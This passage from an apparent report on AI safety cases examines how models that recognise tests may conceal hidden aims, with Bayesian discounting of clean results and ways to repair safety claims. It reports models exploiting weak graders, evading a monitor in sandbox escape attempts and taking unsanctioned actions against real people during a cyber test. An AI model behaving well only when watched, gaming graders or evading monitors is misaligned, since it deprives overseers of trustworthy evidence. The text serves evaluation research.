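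One objection is that aviation regulators also rely on tests and structured safety arguments. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand comparatively well how aircraft fail, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft will meet, whereas nobody has comparable limits for frontier AI. They say they would change their minds if, for example, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. The auditing games described earlier are a partial step towards this, since black-box tools often found the planted behaviours. But the games' builders had trained the models to deny the behaviour when asked, not to stop doing it during tests.

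### What a concealing model would have to do

The theorem covers a model that conceals its aims perfectly. To do the same, a real model would have to recognise tests, decide to behave well in them, succeed every time and keep the plan out of any reasoning that people can read. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are separate abilities that vary independently.

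Even rare mistakes can expose a model with hidden aims if it is tested enough times. Suppose such a model mistakes 1% of tests for real use and misbehaves each time. It has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests, so a clean run would be about 20 times as likely from a harmless model. If it makes the mistake only once in 10,000 tests, it has a 97% chance of passing all 300, and a clean run would be only about 1.03 times as likely from a harmless model. The strength of a clean run as evidence therefore depends heavily on how reliably a model can spot tests.

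A cautious model with hidden aims could lower its risk of being caught by behaving well whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested. It would then behave well in much of its real use too, which makes everyday harm less likely. This offers little protection if the model is waiting for a rare and valuable opportunity, such as access to the systems that monitor it.

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) judges that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, noting that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in reasoning and logs. This calls for some caution, since people can only study the incidents they noticed.

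### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can distinguish tests from real use when asked to. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each transcript to a model and asked it up to five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to have emerged naturally. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

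Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed families. Using one fixed set of question wordings for every model, as earlier researchers had done, could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08.

An AUROC of 0.89 is far below the near-perfect recognition of tests that a model with hidden aims would need to misbehave often and never be caught. But the score probably underestimates what a model could do if it tried, because the method uses only prompting and assumes that the model answers honestly. The score also covers only cases where the model is asked whether it is being tested, so it doesn't show whether a model would consider this unprompted.

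In AISI's tests of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, 凤凰网科技 reported in December 2026. In AISI's tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the model wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. A model can consider whether it is being evaluated without concluding that it is or changing its behaviour, so the 96% is not a rate of concealment.

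Anthropic's own measure is stricter. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a second model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these results from the company's report on Mythos 5.2:

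| Model | Share of audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Even this doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. Readers would need that estimate to decide how far to discount the company's alignment assessment (its judgement of whether the model pursues aims its developer doesn't want).

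### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The most direct way to measure how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour is to change that belief and watch what the model does. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with OpenAI's o3 by editing its written reasoning. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) presents this as confirmation that o3 behaved significantly worse when it did not speculate about being evaluated.

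However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. The effect may differ between models. In November 2026, a small experiment compared two versions of Anthropic's Fable, the general-release counterpart of Mythos, on a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into cheating. When the experimenter added a line to the prompt explaining that the environment measured agents' behaviour, Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%.

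peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, calls these results very tentative, since the work took only a couple of days. But they came with a more worrying observation. Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs across a wider set of honeypots, against about 30% for the next most honest model, Opus 5.5. On an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, it cheated anyway. The author's impression was that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. If so, much of Fable 5.2's improvement on honeypots came from spotting them, and an evaluator with only the honeypot scores would have credited it with more honesty than it had.

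According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after an incident in AISI's security tests. They disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being evaluated, either of which could explain the better behaviour.

The incident shows that suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. AISI had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The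 model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that is hiding its aims has a reason to pass a test it recognises, but a well-behaved model still has little reason to attack people on a weak guess that they aren't real, so an attack is still evidence against the model. Anthropic lowered its confidence after failures of this kind. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

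Good results on alignment tests have become harder to interpret. According to a 2026 Anthropic document cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. Other evaluators have given a conclusion with reservations. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement was about how well the alignment assessment could detect misalignment. METR thought the results might have been weakened by the model's awareness of being evaluated. It also knew of some minor misaligned behaviours that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

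### More realistic tests, and evidence from real use

If models recognise tests because they seem artificial, evaluators can try to make the tests more realistic. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) points out that inconsistent data or tool responses can give a test away. Evaluators can use *EvalDetectBench* to find the tests a model spots most easily, then fix or drop them.

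It is hard to make a test fully realistic, even when it is built from real conversations, as in OpenAI's simulated deployments. Li and colleagues found that traces of the model that wrote the original conversation still affected how much the conversation looked like a test after they replaced its last nine messages. Even after a test is improved, the next model may detect something that earlier ones missed.

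Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI's test was realistic partly because it had a working internet connection, which is also why it affected real people. Open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, but Anthropic notes that it no longer is. The trade-off between realism and safety is sharpest for the behaviours that matter most, since nobody can give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe just to see what it does.

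Observing a model in real use avoids the problem of making a test look real. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is reasonable evidence that a model doesn't misbehave whenever it thinks nobody is testing it, but much weaker evidence that it isn't waiting for a rare opportunity, which ordinary users may never provide.

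### Evidence that a model cannot conceal

An evaluator could instead try to show that a model lacks the skills to hide an aim, as DeepMind did in its argument that a model could not scheme. If the evaluator succeeds, good behaviour in tests becomes useful evidence again, because a model with a hidden aim would probably have revealed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its argument about misalignment with a similar claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

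Evaluators usually measure a model's skill at deception with more behavioural tests, which a capable enough model could fail on purpose. These tests still provide some evidence, because a model that is poor at deception would struggle to fake its failures convincingly, and evaluators can instruct it to conceal something and check whether fine-tuning improves the result. But this approach only works while models are weak, which may not last. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated steps.

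Besides its argument from inability, Anthropic argues that severe, pervasive misalignment would very likely have been noticed. It cites its experience of earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. Evidence about training is especially useful because a model can't change it by behaving well in a test. Experience of earlier models is less independent, since it presumably rests partly on earlier tests with the same weakness. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common, and covert capabilities stronger, than it believes.

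### Suppressing awareness from inside the model

Evaluators with access to a model's internals can try to stop it from recognising a test. They find a direction in its activations that corresponds to this recognition, suppress it, and run the test again. Hua and colleagues tried this on a model they had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that after they adjusted its activations, the model behaved in the test as it did with real users. Anthropic used a similar method on Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

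These results are the core of Apollo Research's case for deeper access, published in May 2026 with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. Apollo argues that reading a model's reasoning is no longer enough to tell whether it suspects it is being tested. In Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, the model stated this suspicion 0.8% of the time, but its internals showed unstated awareness 6.5% of the time. Another Anthropic method, which translates activations into text, found signs of awareness 16% of the time when the model never mentioned it.

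Apollo wants outside evaluators to receive, at minimum, the model's raw reasoning, its activations, all relevant tools, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company suppresses the model's awareness of being tested in its own tests, Apollo thinks outside evaluators should be able to do the same. They should also get any other access the company's internal evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Apollo expects protected, isolated testing environments to deal with the risk of leaks.

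The case for equal access seems strong, because without it outsiders would have to take the company's most informative test on trust. Apollo goes further and tells evaluators to assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Assuming awareness is a sensible precaution, but the findings by Knecht and colleagues suggest that it does not materially affect every result. The o3 experiment needed only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which is a much smaller concession than access to its activations and one a company could grant sooner.

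If the evaluator suppresses the wrong direction, or only part of the right one, the model may still recognise the test while appearing not to. Altering activations can also disturb other behaviour, as it did in the auditing experiments where models confessed to faults they did not have. Any increase in misbehaviour under suppression may therefore be partly a side effect, and finding no increase doesn't prove that the model has no hidden aims.

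Seth and Sankarapu agree that methods for reading a model's internals aren't mature enough to show whether it has hidden aims. They propose a voluntary pilot in which a company supports a safety claim with a linear probe, an experiment that alters activations to find which components matter, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would try to reproduce all three and publish the result either way. The pilot accepts only claims that the verifier can check on fresh examples, such as "the model reliably refuses detailed requests for help with bioweapons", which rules out "the model has no hidden aims". If this kind of evidence proves impossible to reproduce, they want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to support rather than accept weaker evidence.

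## By how much should confidence be discounted?

If some unsafe models behave well only in tests, a clean result should reassure an evaluator less. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the discount, but it needs numbers that nobody has measured. Safety engineers disagree about whether such calculations improve decisions or just make guesses look like measurements.

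### What a pass is worth if models may conceal

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. Thirty of the unsafe ones recognise the test and behave well in it. The test catches 90% of the other 70, so it catches 63 and misses seven. All 900 safe models pass. Of the 937 models that pass, 37 are unsafe, or 3.9%. If none of the unsafe models concealed anything, ten would pass, and 1.1% of the passing models would be unsafe.

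To repeat this with other numbers, let *p* be the chance before testing that a model is unsafe, *d* the chance that the test catches an unsafe model that does not conceal, and *h* the share of unsafe models that conceal. If safe models always pass, then

*P*(unsafe | pass) = *p*[*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)] / (*p*[*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *d*)] + (1 − *p*))

The part in square brackets is the chance that an unsafe model passes. A pass multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by this amount. With *d* at 90% and no concealment, that chance is 0.1, so a pass cuts the odds tenfold. If 30% of unsafe models conceal, it is 0.37, and a pass cuts the odds by a factor of only 2.7. If 90% conceal, it is 0.91, and a pass would lower an evaluator's estimate that the model is unsafe only from 10% to 9.2%.

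Improving the test helps little. With *h* at 30%, even a perfect test (*d* = 100%) lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from 3.9% to 3.2%, because the 30 concealing models still pass. Repeating the test also helps little, because 30 of the 37 unsafe models that passed the first time are concealing. A second test of the same kind can catch only some of the other seven. It lowers the chance from 3.9% to 3.3%, and further repeats can't lower it below 3.2%.

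*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ignoring concealment makes a much larger difference. A company starts with even odds that its coding assistant is misaligned, and assumes that a misaligned assistant would write insecure code in 1% of tests. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it is misaligned fall below 1 in 20,000. Kovařík and colleagues call this the naïve safety case, since it assumes that the assistant doesn't adapt its behaviour to testing. If just 1% of misaligned assistants hid their misalignment perfectly, the odds would never fall below about 1 in 100, however many tests the company ran.

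The limit disappears if concealing models sometimes mistake a test for real use. As the previous section showed, a model that makes this mistake in 1% of tests would probably be caught by 300 independent ones. The evaluator can allow for this by replacing the first *h* in the square brackets with *h*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the chance that the tests catch a concealing model. Raising *s* often reduces the risk more than raising *d*. In the example, catching half of the concealing models would cut the chance that the model is unsafe to 2.4%, whereas perfecting the test for models that don't conceal would cut it only to 3.2%.

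The share that conceals may also depend on what the developer does with the results. If the developer retrains a failing model until it passes, the training may have removed the fault or taught the model to hide it. An evaluator should therefore use a higher *h* for a retrained model than for one that passed the first time.

### How much rests on judgement

The formula also needs a starting belief, and the result depends on it heavily. These are the chances that a model is unsafe after it passes:

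| Concealment and test quality | *p* = 1% | *p* = 10% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None conceal, test catches 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 30% conceal, test catches 90% of the rest | 0.4% | 3.9% | 27% |
| 30% conceal, test catches all the rest | 0.3% | 3.2% | 23% |
| 90% conceal, test catches 90% of the rest | 0.9% | 9.2% | 48% |

Two evaluators could agree on everything about the test, including how many unsafe models would defeat it, and still reach 0.4% and 27% because they disagree about *p*, which the test can't determine. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues thought expert judgement would inevitably remain important in dependability claims, because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge rather than from chance.

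An evaluator might base *p* on how the developer trained the model and on how earlier models turned out. If the evidence about earlier models comes mainly from similar tests, an evaluator who sets a low *p* is assuming, without noticing, that concealment is rare among models.

It is even harder to find a good value for *h*. Researchers built most of the known concealing models for experiments, and those models are not a representative sample of the unsafe models a company might produce by accident. An evaluator also can't use the rate at which a model suspects it is being tested, because suspecting a test is not the same as concealing something.

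The formula can still be useful without exact values. If an evaluator can defend only a range of 5% to 20% for *p* and 10% to 60% for *h*, a model that passes has between a 1% and 14% chance of being unsafe. A cautious evaluator would report the upper figure, in the spirit of conservative Bayesian inference. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies the same kind of worst-case reasoning to self-driving cars.

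Working backwards from the decision may be more practical. Suppose a company will accept at most a 2% chance that the model is unsafe, a limit that should depend on how much harm a wrong release could do. With *p* at 10% and *d* at 90%, the model meets the limit only if no more than about 9% of unsafe models conceal their faults. The company then has to argue that the share is that low. This is still a judgement, but outsiders can challenge it more easily than an overall statement of confidence.

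### When several weak kinds of evidence add up

A different kind of evidence can lower the estimated chance that a model is unsafe below the limit reached by repeating behavioural tests. Suppose a review of training records would expose half of all unsafe models, whether or not they conceal in tests. That is a poor check on its own. But if the model in the original example passed its first test and the review then found nothing, the chance that it is unsafe would fall from 3.9% to 2.0%. Passing a second behavioural test that catches 90% of the unsafe models that do not conceal would lower it only to 3.3%.

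Three such reviews would bring the chance down to about 0.5% if each had an independent chance of exposing an unsafe model. If all three missed the same models, the second and third would add nothing. Combining several pieces of weak evidence therefore helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons.

Safety engineers call an argument with several separate lines of support "multi-legged". *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain facts depend on one another, to examine a two-legged argument that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg is a long run of tests with no detected failures, and the other is a mathematical check that the software meets its specification. The tests provide little support if the "oracle", which judges whether each result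 is correct, misses failures, and the mathematical check provides little if the specification is wrong.

In one example, each of the two legs of the argument left 12% doubt about the claim on its own, and together they left 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given only 1.4%.

The benefit can shrink much further if the legs share an assumption. A mistake in the specification can undermine the mathematical check and can also lead to a mistake in the oracle. Littlewood and Wright considered an assessor who starts with a 20% doubt about the specification, then sees 4,602 clean tests and a successful check. The remaining doubt is 0.02% if the oracle would be right even with a wrong specification, but 9.8% if the oracle is wrong whenever the specification is. The test results are the same in both cases, so this difference of more than 400 times comes entirely from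 the assessor's beliefs about shared mistakes.

Littlewood and Wright found cases where favourable evidence lowered confidence. With one set of beliefs, clean tests alone gave 99.96% confidence, but adding a successful mathematical check reduced it to 96.7%. In their model, imperfect software will almost always fail a check against a correct specification but will always pass one against a wrong specification, so a success can be a sign that the specification is wrong. They did not know whether real experts would hold beliefs that lead to this result, and thought some of the example's numbers looked unrealistic.

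Different kinds of evidence about an AI model usually share the assumption that the model is not concealing anything. A safety case might cite standard test questions, attacks by outside experts and simulated conversations, but a model that recognises tests well enough could defeat all three. For a claim about hidden aims, they are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three independent ones. Training records are more independent of these tests.

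When nobody knows how far the legs overlap, an evaluator can calculate the best and worst cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, take two legs that each give 49% confidence in a claim. Together they give 74% if they are independent, 49% if they rule out exactly the same problems, and 98% if they rule out entirely different ones. The safest policy is to count only the stronger leg until someone shows that the other adds confidence.

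Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined confidence from separate lines of evidence by the assessor's confidence that those lines are diverse enough. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated inspection of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying by 90% confidence that they are independent reduces it to 89.5%. This discount seems too harsh because the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and the testing would still count even if the two lines of evidence overlapped.

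All these gains depend on each leg supporting the whole claim by itself. If an argument needs every step to hold, doubts accumulate. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an argument from Barrett and colleagues that a company would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The company has to detect a new kind of cyberattack (48% confidence), then revise its safety case (81%), then take the system offline (56%). Multiplying these gives only about 22% confidence that the whole process would work.

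*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that high confidence will probably be very hard to reach even for individual claims in a safety case, particularly claims about the future, and harder still for the whole case. It suggests that supporting the same claim with several diverse arguments might help.

### Data that is only partly relevant

An evaluator often has old results that are neither worthless nor fully relevant, such as 3,000 clean tests of a model's previous version. Statisticians can include such data at reduced weight with a power prior. If *q* is the failure rate and *a* is a weight between 0 and 1, then

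updated belief about *q* ∝ starting belief × *L*(new data) × *L*(old data)^*a*

Here *L* is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the data if the failure rate were *q*, and ∝ means "is proportional to". At *a* = 0 the old data has no effect, and at *a* = 1 it counts as much as new data. For *n* clean tests, the likelihood is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so raising it to the power *a* has the same effect as replacing *n* tests with *a* × *n*.

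At a weight of 0.2, the 3,000 old tests count as 600. If the evaluator has also run 400 clean tests of the new version, the total comes to 1,000, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.3%. The limit would be 0.75% without the old tests and 0.09% with all of them at full weight.

Setting the weight also requires judgement. When both versions fail fairly often, an evaluator can compare their failure rates and reduce the weight if the rates differ. If neither version has a recorded failure, their records look the same even if one version is far more dangerous, so this check is least useful for the rare failures that matter most.

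A power prior is also the wrong way to account for concealment. It treats doubtful data as a smaller amount of good data, so a developer can always make up for a low weight by running more tests. At a weight of 0.1, a million tests that the model recognised would count as 100,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.003%. Under the discount formula, extra tests that the model recognises have no effect. Evaluators should use reduced weights for results from an older version of the model or a different group of users, and account for concealment through *h*.

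### Keeping "unknown" apart from "unlikely"

Suppose two evaluators both put the chance that a model is safe at 50%. One has studied it for a month and found evidence on both sides, while the other has never seen it. A single probability doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for more tests.

Belief functions, from Dempster–Shafer theory, distinguish the two situations. An evaluator divides a total of 1 between "safe", "unsafe" and "could be either". Belief that the model is safe is the amount assigned to "safe". Plausibility is 1 minus the amount assigned to "unsafe", so it measures how compatible the evidence is with the model being safe. For the evaluator who found balanced evidence, belief and plausibility might both be 0.5. For the one who knows nothing, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1.

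In the original example, with *h* at 30%, the test would have caught 63% of unsafe models. After a pass, the evaluator can assign 0.63 to "safe", 0.37 to "could be either", and nothing to "unsafe", because a pass is not evidence of danger. If 90% of unsafe models conceal, the split is 0.09 and 0.91. Reporting that the matter is 91% unknown is probably clearer than reporting a 9.2% chance that the model is unsafe, because a reader might mistake the 9.2% for a measured rate.

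This leaves the size of the discount unchanged. If the evaluator uses the theory's standard rule to combine the 0.63 and 0.37 with a starting belief that 10% of models are unsafe, the answer is again 3.9%. The advantage is that an evaluator can report what the test contributed and let readers supply their own *p*.

Decision-makers eventually need a single probability, and producing one requires judgement. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes a related system, subjective logic, which records belief, disbelief and uncertainty together with a "base rate" for use where evidence is lacking. For a yes-or-no claim, the base rate is often 0.5. If belief that the model is safe is 0.63 and uncertainty is 0.37, a base rate of 0.5 gives an 81.5% chance that it is safe, while a base rate of 0.9 gives 96.3%. An evaluator who accepts the default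 is also choosing a starting belief, but doesn't have to defend it.

Bloomfield and Rushby find belief functions plausible for judging individual pieces of evidence but unsuitable for reasoning through a whole safety case. They note that critics have questioned the standard rule for combining evidence, and they take the many rival rules as a sign that the question is unsettled. The standard rule also assumes independent sources, so it can overstate the combined strength of tests that all fail for the same reason.

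### The case against numbers

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) is a review for NASA of twelve techniques, most of which used Bayesian networks or belief functions. Graydon and Holloway made small changes to the examples that the techniques' inventors had published, and found that nine of the twelve techniques gave some implausible answers.

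One technique gave a rating of 0.80 out of 1 to the support for the claim that a system with 21 hazards was safe. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the favourable evidence about one hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence. The rating fell only to 0.77, and the technique still accepted the argument. Next, they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about its behaviour. The rating fell to 0.08, and the technique rejected the argument.

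With another technique, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90% to 86%. But an assessor who didn't trust the list would have little reason to believe that the system was safe.

There was little evidence in favour of the techniques. Graydon and Holloway found one experiment, with 31 master's students, and one survey, of 21 safety experts. They also found no trustworthy source for the numbers that assessors had to enter. They argue that a technique no more accurate than careful judgement may be more dangerous, because people may trust it more.

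Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials gave the plan a "fair chance" but understood the phrase in different ways. The two also acknowledge the danger of relying on numbers. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk while engineers had serious concerns about the seals. In their own method, assessors make a calculation only after they have judged every step of the argument sound and dealt with each serious doubt. The unfavourable evidence about one hazard would have stopped this process before an average could hide it.

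This answers the hazard example, but it helps less with frontier AI. Concealment is a serious doubt that nobody can yet resolve, so confidence in an argument that a model has no hidden aims would probably never be calculated. The choice of formula also matters. Bloomfield and Rushby show that three supporting claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80% can give a confidence in the main claim anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, depending on how the three are related.

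The discount formula avoids the problems in the hazard examples because it covers a single test and follows from the rules of probability. But the complaint about inputs applies to it just as much. A report that gives 3.9% without mentioning that *p* and *h* were guesses would mislead readers more than one that called the evidence weak.

### Grades and ceilings

One alternative is to grade evidence in words. The external reviewers of DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme used five categories: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, they gave no point estimates in their main findings because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. More precise arithmetic also could not settle the main disputes,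 which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

Two reviewers judged that DeepMind's stealth tests gave moderate confirmation that the model was not reliably stealthy on those tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. Comparing the two grades shows how much weaker the evidence is for the claim that matters. But there is no obvious way to combine grades. A reader can't tell whether three pieces of weak evidence amount to moderate evidence without checking whether they share an assumption, and nothing in the grades indicates that this check is needed. The reviewers valued the exercise for making them examine the evidence from different angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

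Another option is to set a fixed limit on how much confidence behavioural evidence can support, however much of it there is. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to limit the weight of behavioural evidence and to treat claims about measurable abilities separately from claims that a model has no hidden objectives, but they don't propose a number for the limit. The DeepMind reviewers draw on experience in other safety-critical industries to argue that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot on their own give enough assurance for a release decision with very high stakes.

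The discount formula supports a ceiling of this kind. With *h* at 30% and *p* at 10%, tests that concealing models always pass can never raise confidence that a model is safe above 96.8%. A regulator could set a ceiling without agreeing on either number, and a developer could not get around it by running more tests. However, a fixed ceiling treats all behavioural tests alike, so a developer who built tests that were much harder for models to recognise would get no credit for them, even though *h* might be far lower.

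For claims about hidden aims, a ceiling on confidence seems the best default, because the main uncertainty is about a number that nobody can estimate well. "Weak confirmation" would be a reasonable maximum when behavioural tests are the only evidence. That limit would be too strict for claims about ordinary mistakes, for which evaluators can report failure rates as usual. The formula is most useful inside an evaluation team, for working out which assumptions the conclusion depends on and which new evidence would change it most. If the team publishes a result from the formula, it should give a range and state the values of *p* and *h*.

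The ceiling on confidence should apply only when a model passes a test, since a model that fails a fair test has shown a real fault. The ceiling should also rise when a developer supplies evidence that would remain reliable despite concealment, such as training records that an outsider has checked. Otherwise developers would have little reason to collect such evidence.

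## How should a safety case change when part of its evidence is missing?

Discounting the evidence determines how much less an evaluator should believe the safety case, but it doesn't change the case's wording. Someone still has to find the claims that depended on the missing evidence and rewrite them.

The invented case described earlier, about biological weapons and a filtered chat service, relied on failed laboratory tests and on outside biologists' unsuccessful attempts to get useful help. Suppose instead that the developer and the biologists could not agree on terms, so the biologists never started.

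### Finding the damage and recording it

The first step is to trace every claim that relied on the biologists, because there are several. If the biologists had also failed to get help, the low test scores would be less likely to reflect poor prompting. They could have judged whether the tests covered the problems an amateur would face. They would also have used the finished service, so their report would have been the only evidence that the filters work. The developer may have relied on their report elsewhere too, for example to argue that its next model is no more dangerous than this one.

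The developer then records the gap as a defeater, a reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document defeaters inconsistently, often without saying who raised one or why someone dismissed it. They propose a standard card that covers what, who, when, where, why and how. A shortened card for the missing biologists might read:

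| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | No outside expert has tried to get weapons help from the service |
| Who and when | The safety team, on 3 March, when talks with the biologists ended |
| Where | The claims that the model lacks the ability, that the tests cover the right problems, and that the filters work |
| Why it matters | Low scores may reflect poor prompting, and nobody has attacked the filters |
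| How to respond | Fine-tune a copy of the model and repeat the tests; limit who can use the service |
| Remaining risk | The developer's own testers may overlook what an outsider would try |
| Reopen when | The model or filters change, or outside biologists become available |

Gohar and colleagues also want the card to keep objections that the team rejected, since a later auditor can learn from the reasons. They have tried the cards on two physical systems that contain software, but not on a frontier model, and they haven't yet studied how well other people can use the cards.

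### Four ways to repair a claim

The developer can narrow a claim, find compensating evidence, restrict the use of the model, or withdraw the claim. The original wording was: "This model, behind a chat service that filters its answers, will not help an amateur make a biological weapon." These are possible replacements:

| Repair | New wording |
|---|---|
| Narrow the claim | "The model failed our laboratory troubleshooting tests when our own staff prompted it." |
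| Add compensating evidence | "The model failed these tests even after we fine-tuned it on correct solutions to similar problems. Nobody outside the company has tested the filters." |
| Restrict use | "The model will not help an amateur make a biological weapon while only identity-checked staff of approved laboratories can use it." |
| Withdraw the claim | "We make no claim about whether this service could help an amateur make a biological weapon." |

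A developer can always narrow a claim with almost no effort, but the narrow claim in the table doesn't cover what the public could do with the service, so it can't support a public release. After any repair, the developer has to check each claim that rests on the repaired one, up to the case's top-level claim.

Compensating evidence has to address the doubt that the missing evidence would have settled. For example, fine-tuning is a good way to check whether the model has an ability the tests did not bring out, as it was in the sandbagging game described earlier, but it doesn't address doubts about the filters. Another 5,000 troubleshooting questions would not help with either problem.

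A restriction also needs evidence. If the new claim depends on identity checks, the developer has to show that the checks work and that staff cannot share their accounts. In this example, the most defensible repair is probably to fine-tune and retest the model, limit access to approved laboratories, and state that no outsider has tested the filters. If the developer can do none of this before the release date, it should withdraw the claim.

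### Compensating evidence in nuclear regulation

Compensating evidence is the easiest of these repairs to abuse, because a developer can usually produce more of whatever evidence it already has. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has detailed expectations for compensating evidence. Nuclear sites use "smart devices", such as sensors and relays with built-in microprocessors, whose manufacturers often treat the software as a trade secret. The site operator may therefore have to justify relying on a device whose source code it has never seen.

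ONR's 2023 guidance for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems*, divides the justification into two "legs". The first, production excellence, is evidence that the manufacturer developed the device to recognised standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. In the second, independent confidence-building, people independent of the supplier examine the finished product and how the supplier made it, preferably with different methods from the supplier's.

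When the production leg has a weakness, the operator carries out compensating activities aimed at that weakness. Existing evidence may be enough to fill a small gap. For example, the CVs and qualifications of the manufacturer's staff might make up for the lack of a formal staff development programme. For a larger gap, the manufacturer may have to improve its design documents so that an assessor can trace the requirements through each stage of development.

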